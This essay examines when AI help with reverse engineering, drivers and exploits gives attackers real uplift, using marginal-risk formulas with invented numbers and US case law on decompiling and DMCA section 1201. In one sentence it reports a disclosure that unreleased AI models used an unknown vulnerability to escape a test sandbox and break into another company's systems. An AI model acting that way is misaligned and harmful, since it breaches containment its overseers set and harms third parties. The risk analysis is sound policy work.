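# When help with reverse engineering and low-level systems becomes cybersecurity uplift

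## Reverse engineering, exploits and the meaning of marginal risk

Reverse engineering means working out how a product functions by studying the product rather than its design documents. It has a long and mostly lawful history. *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) describes it broadly as extracting know-how from a human-made artifact, and includes repair, learning and compatibility among its ordinary purposes. In computing, people use it to write drivers, modify firmware and connect products that their makers never meant to connect. Attackers use it too, because finding a security flaw usually starts with understanding the code around it.

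AI models now supply these skills cheaply, and the companies that run the models have to decide which requests to answer. Refusing everything that could help an attacker would also turn away hobbyists and repairers, who ask many of the same questions. The decision therefore depends on how much an answer adds to what the person could already do, which is hard to measure.

### What people read when they take software apart

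Programmers write software as source code, text that other programmers can follow. A program called a compiler translates the text into a binary, the form the machine runs, and customers usually receive only the binary. According to Samuelson and Scotchmer, this is because most users want the program to work and don't want to read it, and because developers want to keep the source code a trade secret.

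Decompiling turns a binary back into something close to readable source code. The result is a plausible reconstruction, because the binary never contained the programmers' comments or the design specification. The technologist Andrew Johnson-Laird, whom Samuelson and Scotchmer quote, called this missing material "the real crown jewels". The US National Security Agency has given away a decompiler in its Ghidra toolkit since 2019. Such software does the mechanical part, but somebody still has to work out what each piece of the recovered code is for.

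Much of the code that people study this way interacts directly with hardware. Firmware is the software built into a device to control its hardware, such as the code inside a router. A driver is a program that an operating system needs to control a piece of hardware, such as a Wi-Fi card. A communication protocol is a set of rules for how two devices or programs exchange messages, including the order of the messages and how each side proves its identity. Some makers keep their protocols secret rather than publishing them.

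When a manufacturer has published nothing about how its product works, people with different aims have to study the same binary. A hobbyist who wants an old laptop's Wi-Fi chip to run under another operating system needs to know which commands the chip accepts. A repairer needs to know which condition stops a machine from starting. An attacker needs to know where the program takes in outside data and what it fails to check. They probably use the same tool, and their work looks alike for the first few hours or days.

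That work has traditionally been slow, and Samuelson and Scotchmer thought the law could be permissive when a product took rivals long enough to analyse that its maker could earn back its investment before they caught up. They made an exception for boat building, where a competitor could take a mould directly from a finished hull, and accepted that some restriction on such a cheap method might be sound. In a footnote, they report earlier scholarship that applied the same test to decompiling and concluded that it might need regulation if technology ever made it quick and trivial. These arguments concerned copying by competitors, but difficulty has protected insecure products in a similar way, since firmware that takes a specialist a month to read will attract fewer attackers than firmware that anyone can understand in an evening.

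### The stages from understanding to harm

There are several steps between reading a binary and hurting someone, and people with honest purposes also take nearly all of those steps. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

| Stage | Who does it legitimately | What an attacker gains |
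|---|---|---|
| Understand a product | Students, hobbyists, repairers, makers of compatible products | A map of the code, but no access to anyone's system |
| Change one's own copy | Owners, repairers, firms that fix bugs or add features | A device to experiment on |
| Find a flaw | Security researchers, the maker's own testers | A possible way in, of unknown value |
| Prove the flaw | Researchers who need to convince the maker | Confirmation, and the beginnings of an exploit |
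| Build a reliable exploit | Professional testers, some researchers | A tool that works beyond the test device |
| Use it on other people's systems | Testers with the owners' permission | Access or control, and a first victim |
| Do so at scale | Security teams checking large networks they are responsible for | Many victims at little cost each |

The danger rises unevenly down the table. Proving that a flaw exists may only require crashing a program on one's own computer. The program's developer can often act on a report of that crash, but an attacker still has to turn the crash into an exploit that works reliably on machines they have never handled, with other versions and settings. Much of the expert labour in an attack goes into this step.

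An attacker can also start with a finished exploit and use it without understanding the binary, so a request for a working exploit carries a different weight from a request to explain what a function does. Once the exploit exists, a hired tester differs from an intruder only in having the system owner's permission, which nobody can determine from the code.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a tool than without it. Researchers can measure it in a controlled trial by setting two groups the same tasks and giving only one of them access to a model. Marginal risk is the expected harm that one piece of help adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, contrast it with absolute risk, which is the total amount, and note that marginal risk is generally easier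 to estimate. The two can differ greatly. For example, explaining a notorious flaw that every security textbook covers involves a dangerous subject but adds almost no marginal risk.

The idea of marginal risk is older than AI. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. In AI policy, the term came into wider use during the 2024 debate over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who urged people to judge open models against closed models or pre-existing technologies.

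Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of the risk the models add, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions. They applied this procedure to seven published studies of misuse and found six incomplete.

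One case Kapoor and colleagues examined was the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed programs unexpected input to make them fail, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing defences. Defenders had the same tools, as well as bug bounties, which firms pay to people who report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They also noted that moving to closed models would not solve the problem, because looking for vulnerabilities is not in itself misuse and a company that monitors its users must still distinguish legitimate searches from malicious ones.

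Their verdict depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. The assumption of a stable balance looks much weaker now. According to Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and had then broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Those models were unreleased, so the episode does not refute a finding about open ones. It does put the 2024 estimate out of date, but it does not undermine the procedure used to reach it.

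### A formula and two invented examples

For requests of the kind that reverse engineers make, the idea reduces to a short calculation:

added harm = number of ill-intentioned askers × (chance of success with help − chance of success without help) × harm per success

The result means little until someone weighs it against the value that everyone else who asks would lose if the help were refused. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to make this comparison, so it is an addition to their method.

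In one hypothetical request, people ask a model to help them write a driver for a Wi-Fi chip. In another, they ask for a working exploit for a router flaw that the maker has not yet fixed. Every number below is invented, and "success" means breaking into somebody else's system.

| Invented quantity | Wi-Fi driver | Router exploit |
|---|---|---|
| People asking | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill-intentioned people among them | 10 | 50 |
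| Chance of success without help | 2.0% | 2% |
| Chance of success with help | 2.1% | 30% |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Added harm | $500 | $2,800,000 |
| Value of the help to each other asker | $100 | $500 |
| Benefit lost by refusing | $999,000 | $475,000 |

On these figures, the model should help with the driver and decline to write the router exploit, because the exploit's added harm is 5,600 times larger. A factor of 20 comes from assuming more ill-intentioned askers and more damaging break-ins, and the remaining factor of 280 comes from how much more the exploit raises an attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a driver can make a chip work but still needs a way to break into someone else's laptop, whereas the exploit provides a working method of breaking into the router.

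With the router figures, refusing is worthwhile only if the help raises the chance of success by more than about 4.75 percentage points. In real cases, nobody knows how many askers mean harm, and an average harm per success can obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Researchers can most readily test the change in the chance of success, and they have begun to do so in controlled experiments on low-level attack work.

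The driver has a real counterpart, which the programmer Vladimir Varankin announced in March 2026 on a mailing list for FreeBSD, a free operating system. He had rebuilt a driver for a Broadcom Wi-Fi chip with the help of AI agents. In *From "Slop" to System Code*, sk reports that the chip was in a 2016 MacBook Pro and that a first attempt to port the existing Linux code failed. Varankin then had one AI write an eleven-chapter specification, had others proofread it, and gave it to a separate agent, which wrote a new driver from scratch. The driver works but remains experimental. In *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, Varankin (2026) doubts that AI can produce something reliable of this sort in one go, but calls the tools "a huge multiplier" for building and reviewing complex code. An attacker interested in the chip could already have studied the Linux code, so the project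 probably barely changed the chance of a successful attack.

### Adding ability and saving effort

Help can let a novice do something they couldn't do before, or it can act as a multiplier, saving an expert effort so that they can do more of what they could already do.

Musheno pictures an attacker's ability as a ladder whose rungs are expertise, money, tools and access. A gate on the ladder marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. A state already has most of the rungs and a novice has few, so the same answer from a model may make the harm feasible for the state while the novice remains far from it. On this account, a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a constraint that was actually holding an attacker back.

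In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked at phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials or money. Language models write such messages fluently, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another monitoring group saw a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was never the bottleneck, though they allow that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools. Their figures predate current models, so the finding about phishing may no longer hold, but the need to identify what limits attackers still applies.

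Saved effort is easy to miss because the formula above compares chances of success, and an expert's chance may not change. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert needs ten working days to prepare for each target, attacks 25 targets a year and succeeds against 60% of them, which makes 15 victims. If a model cuts the preparation to two days, the same expert can attack 125 targets a year and, at the same success rate, reach 75 victims. That is 60 more victims a year, even though the difference in the brackets is zero.

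A fuller model therefore includes the number of attempts as a separate factor. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They estimate these factors twice, first for a baseline world with little or no AI and then for attackers who use AI. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that such baselines rest on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review.

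Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the risk in seven of their nine attack scenarios. No single factor accounted for most of the increase, and AI did not consistently favour low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. The estimates are weak because human experts assessed the uplift for only one scenario, while language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates at scale. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Still, the results do not support the common assumption that AI mainly helps novices.

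Company rules are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold for cyber risk, which is "material uplift" that would let a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of the field, find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. The threshold is unusually clear about who the person is, but it does not define "material". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that many thresholds do not specify whether they apply to novices or experts. A test built around novices could miss the expert with 60 extra victims.

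### A baseline that moves

The chance of success without help changes as new tools and models become available. Ghidra, released in 2019, lets anyone decompile a file for free, so an AI model that does the same adds less than it would have before then.

In the router example, if somebody publishes an exploit that raises the unaided chance of success from 2% to 28%, the model's help adds only two percentage points, or $200,000 of expected harm. That is below the break-even point, so by the formula the model should answer. The total expected harm is about $3 million, the same as when the model alone supplied the exploit.

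This reasoning becomes risky when the tool that moved the baseline is another AI model. Suppose seven models are released in turn, each raising the chance of success by four percentage points over the last. Every release passes the break-even test, but together they raise the chance from 2% to 30%, the same rise that originally justified refusal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this pattern "risk creep". It also gives the case for a moving baseline, which is that a developer that keeps a fixed standard could put itself at a disadvantage while others continue with weaker safeguards.

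Developers disagree about which baseline to use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world with only the technology of about 2023 from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that companies do not consistently state which they mean. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen developers with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models as a baseline. They doubt that a company can reliably check a rival's capabilities and safeguards, and note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

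It makes sense to judge help with a single request against the alternatives available today, because a refusal achieves little if the person can get the same answer elsewhere in a minute. A decision to release a model to millions of people also needs the older baseline, because comparing the model only with last month's models doesn't show how much the whole series of releases has added.

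## Sega v. Accolade: copying a program to make a compatible one

American courts ruled on reverse engineering long before anyone tried to measure uplift. The disputes arose under copyright law because taking a program apart usually means copying it first. The leading case, Sega v. Accolade (1992), concerned video games.

Sega made the Genesis, a home console that played games from cartridges, and licensed other companies to write games for it. Accolade, an independent developer, wanted to sell Genesis versions of its games, most of which it had already written for other computers. It considered taking a licence but decided against it, because the licence would have made Sega the exclusive manufacturer of every game Accolade produced. It therefore had to work out from Sega's products how to make a cartridge that would run on the console.

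### How Accolade studied the console

In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) described how Accolade bought a console and three Sega game cartridges, wired a decompiler into the console's circuitry and printed out the code. Its engineers marked what the three games had in common, then altered the programs and studied the results. They put their findings into a manual that, by their account, described only what the console required and contained none of Sega's code. Accolade used the manual to make its own games and released the first, "Ishido", in 1990.

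Sega was worried about counterfeiters in Taiwan and elsewhere. Taiwan did not recognise foreign copyrights but did prosecute trademark counterfeiting, and the counterfeiters had learned to alter Sega's games so that its trademark no longer appeared on the screen. Sega responded by adding a start-up check to a new version of its console, the Genesis III. When a player inserted a cartridge, the console looked in a particular place in the game for four bytes spelling S-E-G-A. If it found them, the game ran, and for about three seconds the screen showed a message that Sega had produced or licensed it. A counterfeit that worked would therefore display Sega's trademark and give Sega grounds to sue.

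Accolade learned at a trade show in January 1991 that the check also stopped "Ishido". One of its engineers, Mike Lorenzen, had already noticed a short piece of code in every Sega game that seemed to do nothing, and had suggested in a memo that some future Sega device might need it. Accolade added that code to its new games. The code took up 20 to 25 bytes in games of 500,000 to 1.5 million bytes. The games now ran on the Genesis III, except for one whose programmer had apparently put the code in the wrong place. They also displayed a false message that they came from Sega or its licensees.

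Sega sued in October 1991 over the trademark and soon added a copyright claim. On April 3, 1992, the trial judge ordered Accolade to stop disassembling Sega's code and to stop selling games developed that way. "Disassembly" was the judges' usual word for decompiling. She found that Accolade had copied for a commercial purpose, had probably reduced Sega's sales and could have learned what it needed by other means. Belgard wrote in the trade publication *Microprocessor Report* that he thought the ruling had "effectively outlawed" disassembly.

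### The four factors

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order in August and gave its reasons in October. The judges agreed with Sega that copies made during development can infringe copyright even if the finished product contains nothing copied, and they refused to declare disassembly lawful in every case. But Accolade won on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. To apply it, judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

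In considering the purpose of the copying, the judges counted Accolade's commercial motive against it, but gave this little weight because Accolade had copied the code only to find out what compatibility required. Sega did not own those requirements, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not ideas or methods of operation. The judges also saw a public benefit, since Genesis owners could now buy more independently designed games.

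The effect on the market also favoured Accolade. Reinhardt observed that video game players usually buy more than one game, and that a sports fan might easily want both Accolade's football game and Sega's. Accolade had entered the market as a competitor, and its games did not replace the programs it had copied.

The appeals judges considered the nature of the work important, and the trial judge had ignored it. A reader can learn the system in an accounting textbook without copying the book, but people cannot read a binary that way. A rule against all disassembly would therefore have given Sega control over the functional parts of its code without meeting the stricter tests for a patent.

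This argument worked only if Accolade had no other way to learn the same things. The trial judge had suggested peeling the chips layer by layer, but that yields only a physical diagram of the same unreadable code. The judge's other suggestion was a "clean room", in which programmers work from a specification without ever seeing the original program, much like the AI agent that wrote Vladimir Varankin's Wi-Fi driver. But somebody would still have had to disassemble Sega's code to write the specification.

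Accolade had disassembled entire programs, so the amount it copied weighed against it, but only slightly, because its final use of them was limited.

The court held that disassembly is fair use if it is the only way to access the ideas and functional elements in a program and the person has a legitimate reason for accessing them. It added in a footnote that the first condition will often not be met, because much of what a program does is visible on the screen. The ruling concerned a preliminary order and left Sega free to claim that the finished games infringed its copyright.

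Sega's trademark claim also failed at this stage. The judges held Sega mainly responsible for the false message because it had designed the console to require the name "Sega" in a game's code.

### Where the copy came from

Six weeks before the Sega opinion, another appeals court, the Federal Circuit, ruled against a company that was also trying to get its games onto a rival's console, in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc.* (Rader, 1992). Nintendo's console and its authorised cartridges contained matching chips, and the console would not run any game whose chip did not send the right signals. Atari monitored the signals, then peeled the chips and examined them under a microscope, but failed both times to reproduce the system. In early 1988 its lawyer obtained the source code for the chips' program from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Atari was the defendant in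 a lawsuit about it. Atari used the source code to correct its own transcription of the chips, and then wrote a program that unlocked the console.

Rader held that studying the chips under a microscope to understand the program was fair use, since Atari lawfully possessed them. But he also held that the defence requires an authorised copy, so it could not cover anything derived from the Copyright Office document. Atari's program also contained instructions it did not need to unlock the console, including equivalents of some that Nintendo had since deleted from its own version. Atari said it had kept them in case future consoles required them, but the court dismissed this as speculation. Accolade had also guessed that later consoles might require Sega's unexplained code, but it added the code to its games only after such a console had appeared.

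The evidence about the locks also differed. Nintendo had expert testimony that there were many ways to generate the unlocking signal, whereas Sega had not shown that outsiders knew any alternative to its short code. Reinhardt relied on this difference in a footnote and considered the two decisions consistent.

In *Sony Computer Entertainment Inc. v. Connectix Corp.* (Canby, 2000), the Ninth Circuit applied the Sega rule to an emulator, a program that imitates a machine. Connectix wrote software to play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. Its engineers bought a PlayStation, copied the firmware from a chip inside and ran it with their own imitation of the hardware. They watched the signals, and disassembled parts of the firmware when watching wasn't enough. The finished emulator contained none of Sony's code.

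Sony argued that many of these copies were unnecessary, because Connectix could have disassembled the whole firmware first and written a replacement before building the rest. Canby replied that only the method had to be necessary, however many copies it produced. Engineers made most of the copies by switching on their computers, so Sony's test would have depended partly on whether they left the machines running. The judges also refused to separate "studying" code from "using" it to develop a product, which made the first condition easier to meet. Connectix's engineers admitted that disassembly had sometimes just been the fastest way to fix a bug, but every practical way to study the firmware's functions involved some copying.

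One engineer had also downloaded Sony's firmware from the internet. The judges found that this copy had played a minimal part, if any, in the product, and that Sony could seek damages for it but could not block sales over it. The contrast with Atari's case suggests that an unauthorised copy matters more when the final product owes more to it, although Rader made no such distinction when he required an authorised copy.

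### Reusing an interface

Accolade and Connectix copied large amounts of code while they were learning, but almost none of it ended up in the products they sold. Google, by contrast, included about 11,500 lines copied from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned, in its Android phone system. These lines name the prewritten tasks that a programmer can call on, and Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The Supreme Court held by six votes to two in 2021 that this was fair use, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covers such an interface, without deciding whether it does.

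All four fair-use factors favoured Google, according to Oyez, a Supreme Court archive. The copied lines made up 0.4% of the interface, and Android did not substitute for Oracle's product. The decision supports developers of compatible software who keep the command names that other programs and programmers expect. It probably helps less with a secret protocol, because the Court emphasised that Google had let programmers keep using skills they already had. Dorsey's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) notes that the Court said it was not overturning or modifying its earlier fair-use cases.

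### When a licence forbids it

A buyer can agree by contract not to do things that copyright law allows. Harold Bowers sold add-ons for an engineering design program under a shrink-wrap licence (terms packaged with the software) that prohibited all reverse engineering. A rival, Baystate, obtained copies and three months later released a revised product with many of the same features and some of the same mistakes. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract.

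Baystate argued that federal copyright law overrode the ban. Rader (2003) rejected that argument in *Harold L. Bowers v. Baystate Technologies, Inc.* He reasoned that, unlike copyright, a contract binds only those who agree to it, and that people may sign away their freedom to reverse engineer. He had written the Atari opinion eleven years earlier and left its account of fair use intact. He added that somebody who broke such a contract only to learn unprotected ideas might owe very little. Judge Dyk dissented. He wrote that federal law would plainly override a state law that let publishers cancel fair use by printing a black dot on each copy, and he saw little difference between the dot and a standard licence. Gomulkiewicz, in *Fostering the Business of Innovation*, reports that commentators all criticised the majority opinion but that courts have followed it.

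The Eighth Circuit reached a similar result in *Davidson & Associates v. Tim Jung* (Smith, 2005), deciding for the game company Blizzard. Volunteers had reverse engineered how Blizzard's games communicated with its online service and built a substitute server, bnetd. Blizzard's service checked that each player had a valid key from a purchased game. Bnetd requested a key but did not check it, so pirated copies could connect (Patent Arcade, 2006, a law firm's blog). Blizzard's licence and terms of use both prohibited reverse engineering, and the courts held that the developers had given up any fair-use defence by agreeing to them and had also violated the separate ban on breaking digital locks.

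These contract bans are weak evidence of danger. Bowers's licence prohibited a competitor from copying his program and would also have prohibited an engineer from studying it to make a compatible accessory, though neither activity threatens anybody's computer.

### Harm to a rival and harm to a stranger

The judges in the fair-use cases examined why a company had copied, whether it needed to and what it ended up selling. Nobody claimed that Accolade's manual or Connectix's emulator would help an attacker break into a system, so the judges had no reason to consider that risk. The market factor wouldn't have led them to consider it either, because that factor concerns the copyright owner's sales, and the victims of a break-in are usually other people.

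Piracy was the closest the case came to misuse. Reinhardt called Sega's trouble with counterfeiters regrettable but would not let it justify shutting out a lawful competitor. Accolade's discovery probably added almost nothing to the risk of piracy, because every genuine Sega game contained the start-up code, and anyone who copied a whole cartridge copied the code with it.

Sega knew a method that counterfeiters could have used to avoid the trademark claim that the check existed to create. To show that Accolade did not have to display the trademark message, Sega had produced cartridges that ran on the Genesis III without it, at an extra cost of about fifty cents, but it refused to reveal how. The judges agreed that Sega did not have to disclose the method to Accolade, but pointed out that it could have asked for an order restricting the details to opposing lawyers or independent experts. They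 were thinking of trade secrets, but such an order would also have kept the method from counterfeiters.

Read broadly, these cases protect learning from products one owns. Rader wrote that a person in rightful possession of a copy may make the "necessary efforts to understand" its ideas and processes, and other laws can deal with anyone who later misuses the knowledge. An AI company that refused to explain a binary to someone who owns a copy would then be withholding knowledge that copyright law deliberately leaves open.

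A narrower reading is that the courts decided who may copy a program and did not address security harm. Fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, and winning on it does not make an exploit safe to share. The broad reading is persuasive for understanding a product or making something compatible with it, but it does not support helping people attack others' systems. Even searching for vulnerabilities falls outside what the judges decided, because compatibility was the only legitimate reason they had to recognise. A later court could consider security, because the four fair use factors are not a closed list.

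The judges could also infer Accolade's purpose from its manual, its packaging and the games it had released. But a person who asks an AI model to explain a binary has usually not built anything yet, and their own account is often the only evidence of their purpose.

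## Section 1201 of US copyright law: breaking locks and sharing the tools

In 1998, six years after Accolade won its appeal, Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), under which a legitimate reason for copying a program is sometimes not enough. The act added section 1201 to the copyright statute to protect the digital locks that copyright owners put on their works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Lawyers call getting past such a lock circumvention.

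When Congress passed section 1201, it was mainly worried about films and music. *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (Pillard, 2024) recounts that legislators expected people to get copyrighted works over the internet and feared massive piracy. But the software inside a car or an insulin pump is copyrighted too, and manufacturers now lock it, so the law also affects people who repair machines or look for security flaws. The law treats breaking a lock and supplying the tools to break it as separate offences, which matters when an AI model can write those tools on request.

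### One ban on the act and two on tools

Section 1201, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, first bans circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure meets this definition if people ordinarily need information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to reach the work. Even a weak lock can qualify, because the definition depends on how the lock normally operates. Circumvention includes, without the owner's authority, decrypting the work or bypassing, removing or disabling the lock.

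A separate ban covers tools for defeating these access locks. Nobody may manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide or "otherwise traffic in" a technology, product, service or component if it is primarily designed for circumvention, has only limited commercial use apart from circumvention, or is marketed by its supplier for that purpose. Appeals courts have upheld criminal convictions for selling fake satellite television cards and for selling chips that let game consoles run pirated games.

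Congress also banned tools for breaking copy locks, which let a person see a work but not copy it. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17*, Congress did not ban the act of breaking a copy lock, although what the person does afterwards may infringe copyright.

Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but circumvention is a separate violation. If Sega had encrypted its cartridges and the 1998 law had applied, Accolade might have been entitled to copy the code and still have broken the law by decrypting it. Congress partly addressed this problem with permanent exceptions, three of which matter most for reverse engineering.

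| Exception | Conditions for breaking an access lock | Permission to make or share tools |
|---|---|---|
| Interoperability, subsection (f) | The person has a lawful right to use the program and is solely trying to identify what an independently created program needs to work with other programs. The information was not already readily available to them, and the analysis does not infringe copyright. | They may develop tools needed for this work, and share tools and findings solely to enable interoperability, if doing so does not infringe copyright or break other laws. |
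| Encryption research, subsection (g) | The person lawfully obtained a copy of a published work, needs to break the lock for good-faith research and first made a good-faith effort to get permission. The act does not infringe copyright or break other laws. | They may develop tools for their own research and give them to collaborators, including someone checking the results. |
| Security testing, subsection (j) | The computer's owner or operator has authorised the access, and its sole purpose is good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a flaw. The act does not infringe copyright or break other laws. | They may develop and distribute tools for the sole purpose of such testing, if the tools do not otherwise violate the ban. |

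For encryption research, a judge also considers the person's training or employment, whether they notified the copyright owner, and how they published their findings. For security testing, the judge considers whether the tester used the findings only to protect the system's owner or shared them directly with the developer, and whether they handled the findings in a way that would not help someone breach security. Much of this evidence does not yet exist when somebody asks an AI model for help.

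The interoperability exception is also narrower than it may look. When the bnetd developers raised it as a defense against Blizzard, the Eighth Circuit rejected it because their circumvention amounted to infringement.

### Publishing a program and publishing a paper

The best-known case about tools concerned DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption on film DVDs. In September 1999, according to The IT Law Wiki, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian named Jon Johansen and two others reverse engineered a licensed DVD player, found the algorithm and keys that protected the films, and used them to create DeCSS. Johansen said he wanted to play DVDs on Linux, a free operating system. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, after he put DeCSS on the magazine's website.

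The studios did not have to show that Corley had copied a film. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, rejected the interoperability exception partly because it lets people share only what they have learned from their own reverse engineering, and Corley had taken DeCSS from elsewhere. Kaplan ordered him to stop posting the program and linking to other copies.

Newman (2001) upheld the order for the Second Circuit in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley*. He accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers use it to communicate with one another. But code also makes a computer do something, and he held that Congress could regulate this function without suppressing the ideas the code expressed. He also held that fair use does not guarantee people access to a work by their preferred method or in its original format.

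Other websites already offered DeCSS, so Corley's copy probably added little to what a pirate could obtain. In an assessment of marginal risk, this would have counted in his favour, but the tool ban has no exception for tools that are easy to find elsewhere.

A second dispute concerned a research paper and never produced a ruling on the law. In September 2000, a music industry group invited the public to try to defeat several technologies for protecting digital music, including watermarks, which are faint signals hidden in a recording. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleagues reported defeating the watermarks. They declined the prize money because claiming it would have required them to keep their methods confidential. In April 2001, shortly before they were to present a paper, the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to warn them that disclosure could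 expose them to action under the DMCA.

The team withdrew the paper and then sued for the right to publish it. The association said it had never intended to sue, and the researchers presented their work that August. A federal judge dismissed their case in November, so no court decided whether a paper explaining how to defeat a lock could count as a banned tool. The threat delayed publication even though the industry had invited people to attack the technology.

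### Printer cartridges and garage doors

Makers of ordinary products soon tried to use section 1201 against competitors. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that buyers return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip in each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which would not work if the exchange failed. Static Control sold other companies a replacement chip that imitated Lexmark's so they could refill the cartridges. A trial judge blocked sales of the chip in 2003, but the Sixth Circuit lifted the order in 2004 in *Lexmark v. Static Control*.

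Lexmark said its code exchange protected two programs, one in the cartridge and one in the printer. The appeals judges thought copyright probably did not protect the cartridge program, which was very short and measured toner. Copyright did protect the printer program, but anyone who had bought a printer could read that program directly from the printer's memory. The exchange kept people from using the printer but not from reading the code, so in the court's view it did not control access to the copyrighted work.

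*Chamberlain v. Skylink*, also decided in 2004, concerned garage-door openers. Chamberlain's opener used a code that changed each time, which the company said protected against burglars who record the signal. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the door without following the changing code. Chamberlain argued that the remote circumvented a lock on the opener's copyrighted software.

The Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink, holding that section 1201 applies only if the circumvention has "a reasonable relationship" to a right that copyright protects. Homeowners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought, and Chamberlain had not shown that the remote led to any copying. Chamberlain therefore had no claim under section 1201, even though it had described the changing code as a security feature.

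Both decisions favoured companies that supplied tools, so a device that imitates a rival's signal is not automatically illegal. But the decisions may not protect toolmakers in other courts. Pillard noted in a footnote that no other federal appeals court had adopted Chamberlain's requirement of a link to copyright, and that the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2010. She left the question open because nobody had asked her court to decide it.

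### Exemptions that last three years

Congress also created a way to add temporary exceptions. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt people from the ban on breaking locks if the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, their lawful use of a particular class of works. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, first collects evidence and makes a recommendation. The Librarian granted two exemptions in the first review, in 2000, and more than two dozen in 2024.

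The 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) renewed the exemption for good-faith security research. It covers a researcher who works on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator has agreed. The work must take place in an environment designed to avoid harming anyone, and the researcher must use the findings primarily to make such devices or their users safer. The exemption does not protect the researcher from other laws, including the one on computer intrusion.

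Other exemptions cover changes that owners make to their own products. People may unlock a phone to connect it to another network if that network's operator allows it. They may also "jailbreak" phones, smart televisions, voice assistants and routers, which means bypassing restrictions on the software the device will run. Owners of cars, boats and tractors may break locks when necessary for diagnosis, repair or lawful modification. The exemption for consumer devices is narrower, covering maintenance and repair but not modification in general. For game consoles, it allows only work on the disc drive, and the repairer must then restore the lock.

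These exemptions apply only to the act of breaking an access lock. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) states that the Librarian has no authority to make exceptions to the bans on tools. A farmer may therefore break the lock on a tractor's software to repair it, but the repair exemption does not allow a company to sell the farmer a program that does so. The seller would have to rely on a permanent exception or show that the bans did not cover the program. In practice, the exemption is most useful to people who can write the program themselves.

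The tool bans also cover services, so a hired mechanic may be at legal risk too. A 2024 exemption allows vehicle owners, lessees and "those acting on their behalf" to access the data a vehicle produces. It covers the helper's act of breaking the lock, but the Librarian could not protect the helper from a claim that the work was itself a banned service.

The reviews are a poor guide to whether an activity is dangerous. In 2024, opponents of the exemption for repairing medical devices argued that it undermined federal safety standards. The Register replied that her office generally does not consider other regulatory schemes, because the review concerns copyright, and that repairers must still obey those other laws. The security research exemption does require precautions against harm, but nobody in the process has to estimate how much an exempted activity would help an attacker.

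### The 2024 refusal and the next review

The Register recommended renewing every exemption that someone had petitioned to renew. An exemption that let disabled players use alternative video game controllers lapsed because nobody asked to renew it. Repair advocates wanted a new exemption for all commercial and industrial equipment but got one only for food preparation machines in shops and restaurants, where the Register found enough evidence of harm.

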